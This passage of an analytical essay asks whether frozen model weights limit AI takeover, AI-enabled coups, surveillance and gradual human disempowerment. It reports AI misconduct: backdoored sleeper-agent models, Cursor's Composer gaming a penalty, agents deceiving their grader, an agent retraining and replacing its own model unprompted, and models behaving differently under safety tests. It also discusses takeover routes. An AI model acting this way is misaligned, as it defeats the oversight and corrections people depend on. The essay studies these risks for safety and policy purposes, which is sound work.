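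Keeping power might require more learning than gaining it. A takeover is irreversible by definition, so the AI would have to stay in control as the world changed and people kept looking for its weaknesses. A flaw in the Go program KataGo went unnoticed for about three years before the right kind of search found it. A frozen AI in power with a similar flaw might eventually lose control, unless people no longer had the means to exploit it. But an AI that ran the world's data centres could train its own successors, and would then no longer depend on a fixed set of skills.

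### The five questions applied to takeover

Training data covers many of the separate skills an AI takeover would require, but it contains no example of a successful one. A takeover is also hard to rehearse, and failed attempts alert people and may end the campaign. Humans would adapt as well, though perhaps much more slowly than a skilled game player. The AI could use notes to record the facts of a long campaign, but they might not correct its blind spots. Human supporters could do some of the learning, and successor models could do much more if the AI controlled their training.

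Frozen weights offer real protection against a long, contested takeover if people notice it early and keep control of training, but little against a fast strike by a sufficiently capable model or against AI systems that people have already put in charge.

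## Could frozen AI concentrate power or slowly displace human control?

AI could leave most people without power even if it has no aims of its own. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, for example, rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Officials ignored his orders, a general strike cut off water and electricity, and he gave up within a week. He might have lasted longer if he'd had obedient machines to run the ministries and power stations.

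People could lose this protection suddenly if a small group used AI in place of those who would refuse, or slowly if companies and governments replaced people with AI for ordinary reasons until hardly anyone in charge had to listen to them.

### Soldiers who never refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a few people could seize power through AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to the most capable models.

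A head of state could openly order the armed forces to use AI that obeys him personally. The AI would not need to learn on the job. A conscript may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes his cousins, but a frozen model that has passed its tests for obedience will probably keep obeying.

AI also doesn't have to replace every soldier. Suppose a coup needs *N* units to obey, each human unit refuses with probability *q*, and a single refusal stops the coup. If AI that always obeys replaces a share *a* of the units, the chance of success is

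(1 − *q*)<sup>(1 − *a*)*N*</sup>.

With 20 human units and a 10% chance that each refuses, the coup succeeds 12% of the time. If AI replaces 15 of them, it succeeds 59% of the time. These figures are illustrative, because real refusals spread from one unit to another. Plotters could raise their odds further by replacing the units most likely to refuse.

Someone inside an AI company could instead plant a hidden loyalty, which changes a model's behaviour only after a certain signal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't stop the models from inserting the flaws. A hidden loyalty works with frozen weights. Learning on the job might even make it less reliable, since new training tends to overwrite old. The loyalty could also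 spread if the disloyal model helped to train its successors.

A company's leaders might also keep its best model to themselves and use it to plan a coup or break into military networks. A model that learned on the job would help them respond when the government fought back, but they could also watch what happens and change a frozen model's instructions. Most coups succeed or fail within days, which leaves little time for learning to matter. The bigger obstacle is the models' skill, since Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and cyberattack, and current models do so in only some of them.

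If plotters use a misaligned AI to stage a coup, it might take power for itself. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

### Watching and administering a country

A new regime also has to watch its opponents and run the country, possibly for decades. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. Suppose each of the 16 million produced 10,000 tokens of messages and speech a day, and a small model could read a million tokens for ten cents. Reading everything would cost $16,000 a day, plus the cost of collecting it. The model does much the same thing with each message, so it doesn't have to improve.

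It would make many mistakes. If 1,600 of the 16 million were active dissidents, and the model flagged 90% of them and 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 161,000 people, fewer than 1 in 100 of them dissidents. That list would be of little use to police who had to justify each arrest in court, but a dictatorship could use it to decide whom to watch more closely. Dissidents would also invent code words, which a frozen model might miss at first. But once an analyst worked out a code and explained it in the prompt, every copy of the model could use it immediately.

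Routine administration is harder because much of it depends on local rules and unusual cases. In Tablan and colleagues' test with a simulated bank, Claude Sonnet 5 failed most of its trials even when it could store corrections, which is too unreliable to run a tax office well. But a government that doesn't fear its citizens can tolerate bad decisions, or simplify its rules until a model can apply them. So frozen models seem good enough for mass surveillance, but a regime that replaced most of its officials with them today would probably govern badly.

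### Who decides what a deployed model will do?

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two of these uses. Anthropic's terms barred the American military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed that contracts with AI suppliers permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and in March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered the removal of its products within 180 days.

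Part of the legal argument was about what a developer can do to a frozen model. A Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that it could not. Deployed Claude models are static, and Anthropic can't alter them, shut them down or see what the military asks them. The two limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

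In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Judge Gregory Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May, saying that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

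The two courts' views of the technology are compatible. Once a model is on the military's computers, the military decides what to ask of it, within whatever limits the developer trained into it. Over several releases, the developer has more influence because the military needs the new versions. If models learned on the job, the military could adapt one to its own purposes and would need the developer less. Frozen weights therefore give AI companies some power to restrain a government that abuses AI.

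That power is limited, and not everyone thinks companies should have it. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). That is a reasonable position in a democracy, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the Pentagon during the contract talks that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. A government can also change suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised its concerns, and Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the same demands or risk the same label. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

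### Rules that outlast their authors

Limits that a developer trains into a model can be harder to escape than limits in a contract. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The agency had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to arrange a suitable version.

A government that relied on frozen models would apply the same trained-in rules consistently to millions of decisions until somebody replaced the models. Human officials retire, lose faith in a policy, or start to overlook offences that the public no longer cares about, and this often weakens unjust laws before anyone repeals them. A frozen model wouldn't change in these ways, so it could keep an old rule in force for longer.

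Freezing a model could protect people as well as harm them. If developers train models to refuse to help with coups, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, frozen copies will tend to keep refusing no matter who is in office. But a junta that controlled training could make its own rules just as durable. Prompts can override some of this training, and anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model, so the rules last only as long as the people in control want them to.

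### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without anyone seizing power. People influence economies, cultures and states partly by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence comes at least as much from the fact that these systems can't work without human labour and thought, a dependence that AI could end.

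In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, that money would go to the owners of AI or to AI systems themselves, and companies would have less reason to serve everyone else. A company that kept people in charge out of caution could lose business to rivals that didn't. People might remain comfortable but decide very little. In a worse case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

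An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which has limited the harm culture can do. That limit weakens if AI can create ideas and spread them among other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. A pattern can therefore survive from one frozen model to the next because people publish it.

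States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue need them less and often give them less say. Profits from AI could put many more governments in that position. An automated police force would also make protest easier to suppress.

Changes in one system can speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby for favourable laws and make AI more popular, which increases their profits further. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now need the state for their income even though it no longer depends on them.

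None of this requires any single model to learn on the job. Companies try AI in different roles, keep the profitable uses and copy one another, while developers supply better models. The models do have to be good enough to replace people.

### Would people let it happen?

Voters could resist while they still had power. There is good reason to doubt that people lose their rights as soon as a state stops needing their labour. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in many democracies although they no longer work, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still taxes its people and needs them to work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, explain them and carry them out.

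Trustworthy AI advisers might warn people about what they were losing. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because each AI system could do exactly what its user asked while competition pushed society in a direction nobody wanted. This argument is weaker if people can use the same advisers to negotiate limits on that competition, as countries have sometimes done with weapons.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Someone who thinks frozen models will reach a ceiling could raise the same objection, since people would keep their influence if AI stopped replacing them partway. Progress has shown no sign of stopping so far, but it may not continue until AI can do every kind of work.

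### Handing over decisions

Some people already let AI make personal decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. In one pattern, users asked what to write to a romantic interest, appeared to send Claude's words with little or no change, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than 100 times in a conversation. A few users later regretted such messages, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

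Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service with 800 million weekly users would have 80,000 such conversations a week if each user had only one conversation. Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

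Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trained its next model on user approval could therefore unintentionally encourage the habit, even if no model learned while in use. The study covers single conversations, so it is weak evidence about whether societies are losing control. Asking for advice is often sensible, and Sharma and colleagues don't count deference in itself as disempowerment.

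### Can AI replace workers without learning their jobs?

If Dwarkesh Patel is right that models that never improve make poor employees, most people will keep their jobs, and with them the power to strike or refuse orders. The best test of his claim on remote work is the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took professionals an average of more than 25 hours each. Human judges decide whether an AI agent's finished work is at least as good as the professional's.

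When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had succeeded on 8.3%. Some of the improvement came from better software around the models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

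A sceptic can fairly reply that the best agent still failed on five projects out of six. The index may also overstate what frozen models can do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelancer can complete a project from a brief, but an employee is expected to know the clients' preferences by the second year. Regular releases from the developer raised the scores more than sixfold, but a general release doesn't teach a model about one company's clients. The company would have to write that knowledge down or pay for extra training.

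Data on employment are harder to interpret. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. They controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hurt some of the same occupations. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption across the whole labour market. Both studies predate the strongest current models. If AI did cause the fall, beginners may have been affected first because experienced workers know things that a frozen model doesn't. But companies that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced workers, which would give them another reason to automate.

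Healthy wages wouldn't prove that people are safe either. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, because people become more productive at the remaining ones. Wages then collapse before automation is complete.

Workers can also lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. An employer facing a strike only needs AI that can keep the business going until the strikers give in. A frozen model could do this for many office jobs sooner than it could replace the staff permanently. Robots can't yet do the physical work of electricians, nurses or lorry drivers, which is the main reason a general strike like the one that defeated the Kapp putsch would still work today.

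### Verdict on the five questions

Most of the knowledge needed for surveillance and for much office work is in the training data or in documents, but much of what experienced staff know about their own workplace is not. Notes can give a frozen model an office's rules and records, but perhaps not the judgement that staff build up over years. Coup plotters, managers and developers can do much of the learning for the model. Companies can try AI in one role after another and usually see whether it pays, while plotters whose coup fails may not get a second attempt. Dissidents, voters and unions adapt, but rulers and employers can adapt in response.

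Freezing a model's weights offers little protection against a small group using obedient AI to concentrate power, provided the models are skilled enough. It offers more protection against AI gradually replacing people, because AI that can't learn a job is less attractive to employers. That protection shrinks as new releases become able to do more of the work, and people could lose much of their influence before AI can replace them all.

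## How much protection do frozen weights give, and for how long?

Freezing a model's weights limits what it can learn, but it also keeps the model as it was when the developer tested it. This could protect people even from models that are already skilled enough to do harm.

### The model that passed the tests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before its release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and is of limited use for exploiting software flaws. These findings hold until the next version if CodeBot's weights are frozen, but gradually stop applying if the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

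This could happen within months without anyone attacking the system. Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Users who are refused often reply that they are professionals, and usually they are, so a system that learns from users' satisfaction learns to give in. It might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. Constant retesting wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests too.

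CodeBot is hypothetical, but Cursor's Composer did something similar when it learned to issue invalid commands to avoid a penalty. Frequent updates also create more chances for a dangerous change to get past the tests. Suppose one update in 1,000 makes a dangerous change that the tests don't catch. A developer that updates its model four times a year has a 0.4% chance of releasing such a change within the year. A developer that updates every five hours makes about 1,750 updates a year and has an 83% chance. This comparison overstates the risk of fast updating, since a small update changes less than a new release and the developer can replace a bad version within hours. But no one can finish a 16-hour planning exercise on a version that is replaced after five hours.

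Fixed models are also easier to regulate. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A smaller model that gained dangerous abilities in use could fall outside these rules. Blame would also be harder to assign for a model that keeps learning. If a model gradually learns to discriminate by race from an insurance agent's daily work, the agent caused the harm but probably had no idea how to prevent it.

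### Values and missing knowledge

If a model learned on the job, its goals might also change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), part of a LessWrong series by researchers at the AI safety group Aether, describes several ways this could happen. During ordinary training, a developer can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour, but a model learning at work learns whatever the job rewards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become more manipulative. A model in the same job might change in the same way.

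Reflection could also change a model's values. A model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it might decide that one of them always comes first. It might also replace many values with a single principle, as some people do when they become utilitarians. The result could be admirable or horrifying. A frozen model without notes loses such a conclusion when the session ends, but a model that updates its weights could keep it.

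There is little direct evidence on how likely this is. In *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026), the Aether group's small survey of AI safety researchers, eight of nine respondents expected that language-model agents that learn continually would reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected that reflection would significantly change the goals of the first such agents to be economically transformative.

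Freezing also makes it harder to restore knowledge that a developer left out of the training data. A user can paste the missing material into the context window, but a frozen model can learn only a limited amount from it. A model that learned from its users could take in far more, and a malicious user could supply the material in small pieces, which would be harder to detect than a whole file of training data. Freezing does not protect models whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy can continue the training.

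### What notes undo

External memory removes some of this protection even if the weights never change. If an agent decides that one of its values outranks the others and writes this down, its later sessions can read the note. Agents that share a file can also pass ideas to one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 spread a false belief about their grader through a message board, and an aim could probably spread in the same way. An agent could also start new agents with copies of the files that define its personality, which is much simpler than stealing a model's weights.

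Notes also make tests less informative, because evaluators usually examine a model before it has any history, while people may use it with months of accumulated notes. The Aether researchers think evaluators could make up a memory store of the right size, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. The test results would still apply to the weights in use, but not to the weights and notes together.

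Even so, notes are safer than changes to the weights, because someone can delete a note that causes trouble, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. For this reason, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* (2026), from the same series, recommends that agents store what they learn in plain language that people can read, edit and undo. This works only if somebody reads the notes, and one respondent to the survey warned that there might be far too much text for people to review.

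Evaluators could also test how a system changes instead of testing it once. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting it through a long series of controlled sessions and training a second model to forecast its later behaviour. They acknowledge that this could fail if tiny differences in early experience lead to very different behaviour later.

### When the world changes and the model doesn't

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that "fixed policies are not a viably safer alternative", because the world keeps changing after release. Some changes come from the system's own actions, as when a recommendation service alters its users' tastes. Conditions also change by themselves, owners revise their goals, and events occur that no training covered. In their view, a frozen system therefore gets worse until people intervene, and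 both the decline and the intervention carry risks.

Some good examples show the benefit of learning on the job. In a simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller failed as the friction grew, while one that kept learning continued to work. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that matched drivers with passengers and learned from each match. It brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened passengers' waits.

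But Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that get a trustworthy measure of success while in use. Lyft has one because it can count completed rides, but a general assistant mostly gets signs of its users' approval, the same signal that weakened CodeBot's refusals. Developers can also keep a model current by retraining it between releases. Behdin and colleagues object that this makes adaptation depend on what people notice and when, but if a model might help build a weapon, much of the benefit of retraining this way is that people have time to check it.

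For most of these threats, a frozen model becomes less dangerous as it goes out of date. It knows less about current software, for example. Its safeguards, however, can also become less effective, because attackers can keep looking for ways around a fixed set of refusals, much as the researchers looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. A developer that could correct the model the same day would close these gaps sooner, though it can already close some of them by changing the filters around a frozen model.

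### A treaty against learning on the job

In a February 2026 interview, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Dario Amodei whether millions of interacting AI agents might drift away from human values. Amodei answered that fixed weights had made this problem easier, because every agent is in effect the same person. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, and he doubted that it was needed. He suggested that the way to make AI safe might be to leave out continual learning, and that countries could agree to do so by treaty. He remained very sceptical, but thought the idea "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival".

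Such a treaty would have to define learning. A ban on every lasting change would outlaw the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude, which would be very unpopular. Banning only weight changes would still allow a good deal of learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will by itself provide quite useful continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

The treaty would also have to define when retraining becomes learning on the job. Most developers release a model every few months, but Cursor released one every five hours. The most workable rule might allow any change to the weights if the new version passed a full set of safety tests before anyone used it. Testing would then limit how fast a model could learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looser rules, such as a limit on how far a model may drift before someone has to retest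 it, or a compulsory log of what it has learned. It acknowledges that nobody has fully worked these out.

An inspector with access to a computer could check compliance fairly easily. The inspector could compare a short digital fingerprint of the approved weights with one computed from the weights in use, since altering even one weight changes the fingerprint. But the inspector would need access to every computer running the model, including those that developers use for their own research. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each user's version of a model could also invade people's privacy.

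Models with public weights would be much harder to police. A government can't inspect every private computer, and the owner may not know that a model has changed. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to.

Even if everyone obeyed a treaty requiring frozen weights, most of the threats would remain. A frozen model could still advise on a known weapon, break into unpatched networks, help build its successor or serve the leaders of a coup. The treaty would help most against an AI that had to outlast human opponents, provided the treaty also stopped that AI from training successors. It might also slow the replacement of workers, which is one reason companies would resist it.

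### How soon could the limit disappear?

Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that models could start learning on the job soon. A leading model's weights contain more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes, and its context window can hold hundreds of pages, but nothing moves information from the context into the weights. Knoche calls this an overhang because both parts are already so powerful that models might improve abruptly if researchers found a way to connect them.

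Knoche's main evidence is two experimental designs. Titans, from Google, adds a memory network that changes its own weights during use, especially when the input is surprising. Hope, by the same researchers, has parts that change at different speeds, so the fast parts can pick up new information and the slow ones can retain it. In one experiment, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost much of the first language when they learned the second. A model with three of these memory layers did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

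These experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Cost is another obstacle, because providers save money by serving many users at once with the same weights, which they couldn't do if every user's copy were different. Knoche therefore expects early uses where many people can share an update, or where a company will pay for its own version. A commenter on his post thinks the real obstacle is a lack of training data. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so models have few examples of this process to imitate.

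Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gives a longer wait if learning on the job needs an entirely new approach. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he expects an advance as big as the transformer in about nine years, and one as big as deep learning in about sixteen. The rule implies a 64% chance that the first takes more than five years, and a 76% chance that the second does. Alexander regards his figures as upper limits because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects a new method to spread faster than the transformer did, since companies already have the computing power to scale it up. But he thinks they won't take a risk on a new method while language models keep improving, which could keep weights frozen for longer.

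Steven Byrnes doubts that language models can ever learn well enough to build new fields of knowledge without human help. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he leaves open whether a separate program could make up for this by repeatedly collecting data and retraining the model. But he thinks researchers will very probably build AI that works more like a brain and never stops learning. Most jobs don't require inventing a field, so a much weaker kind of learning could be enough to replace workers.

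*Perspectives on continual learning* collects several forecasts, which vary widely, partly because people mean different things by continual learning. In December 2025, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning within a year. Two months earlier, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had said it would take about a decade to fix the faults of AI agents, including their inability to learn continually. Zvi Mowshowitz expected stored skills and context to be good enough, and thought this would be clear by the end of 2026. In the paper's own survey, five of seven researchers put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%, and the answers ranged over 70 percentage points. One who said 40% would have said 65% for working prototypes.

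By December 2026, the leading general-purpose products still had fixed weights, so the optimists were right only if notes and long contexts count as continual learning. Many researchers seem to count them. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context.

The protection from frozen weights will probably end at different times in different places. The Aether researchers think developers may keep agents that can change without restriction mostly for internal use, and release tested, frozen copies to the public. In that case, most people would still be using frozen models after the developers' own research agents had begun to learn on the job. The protection would end first inside the AI companies, where a model trying to take over would have the best chance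 of influencing how its successors were trained.
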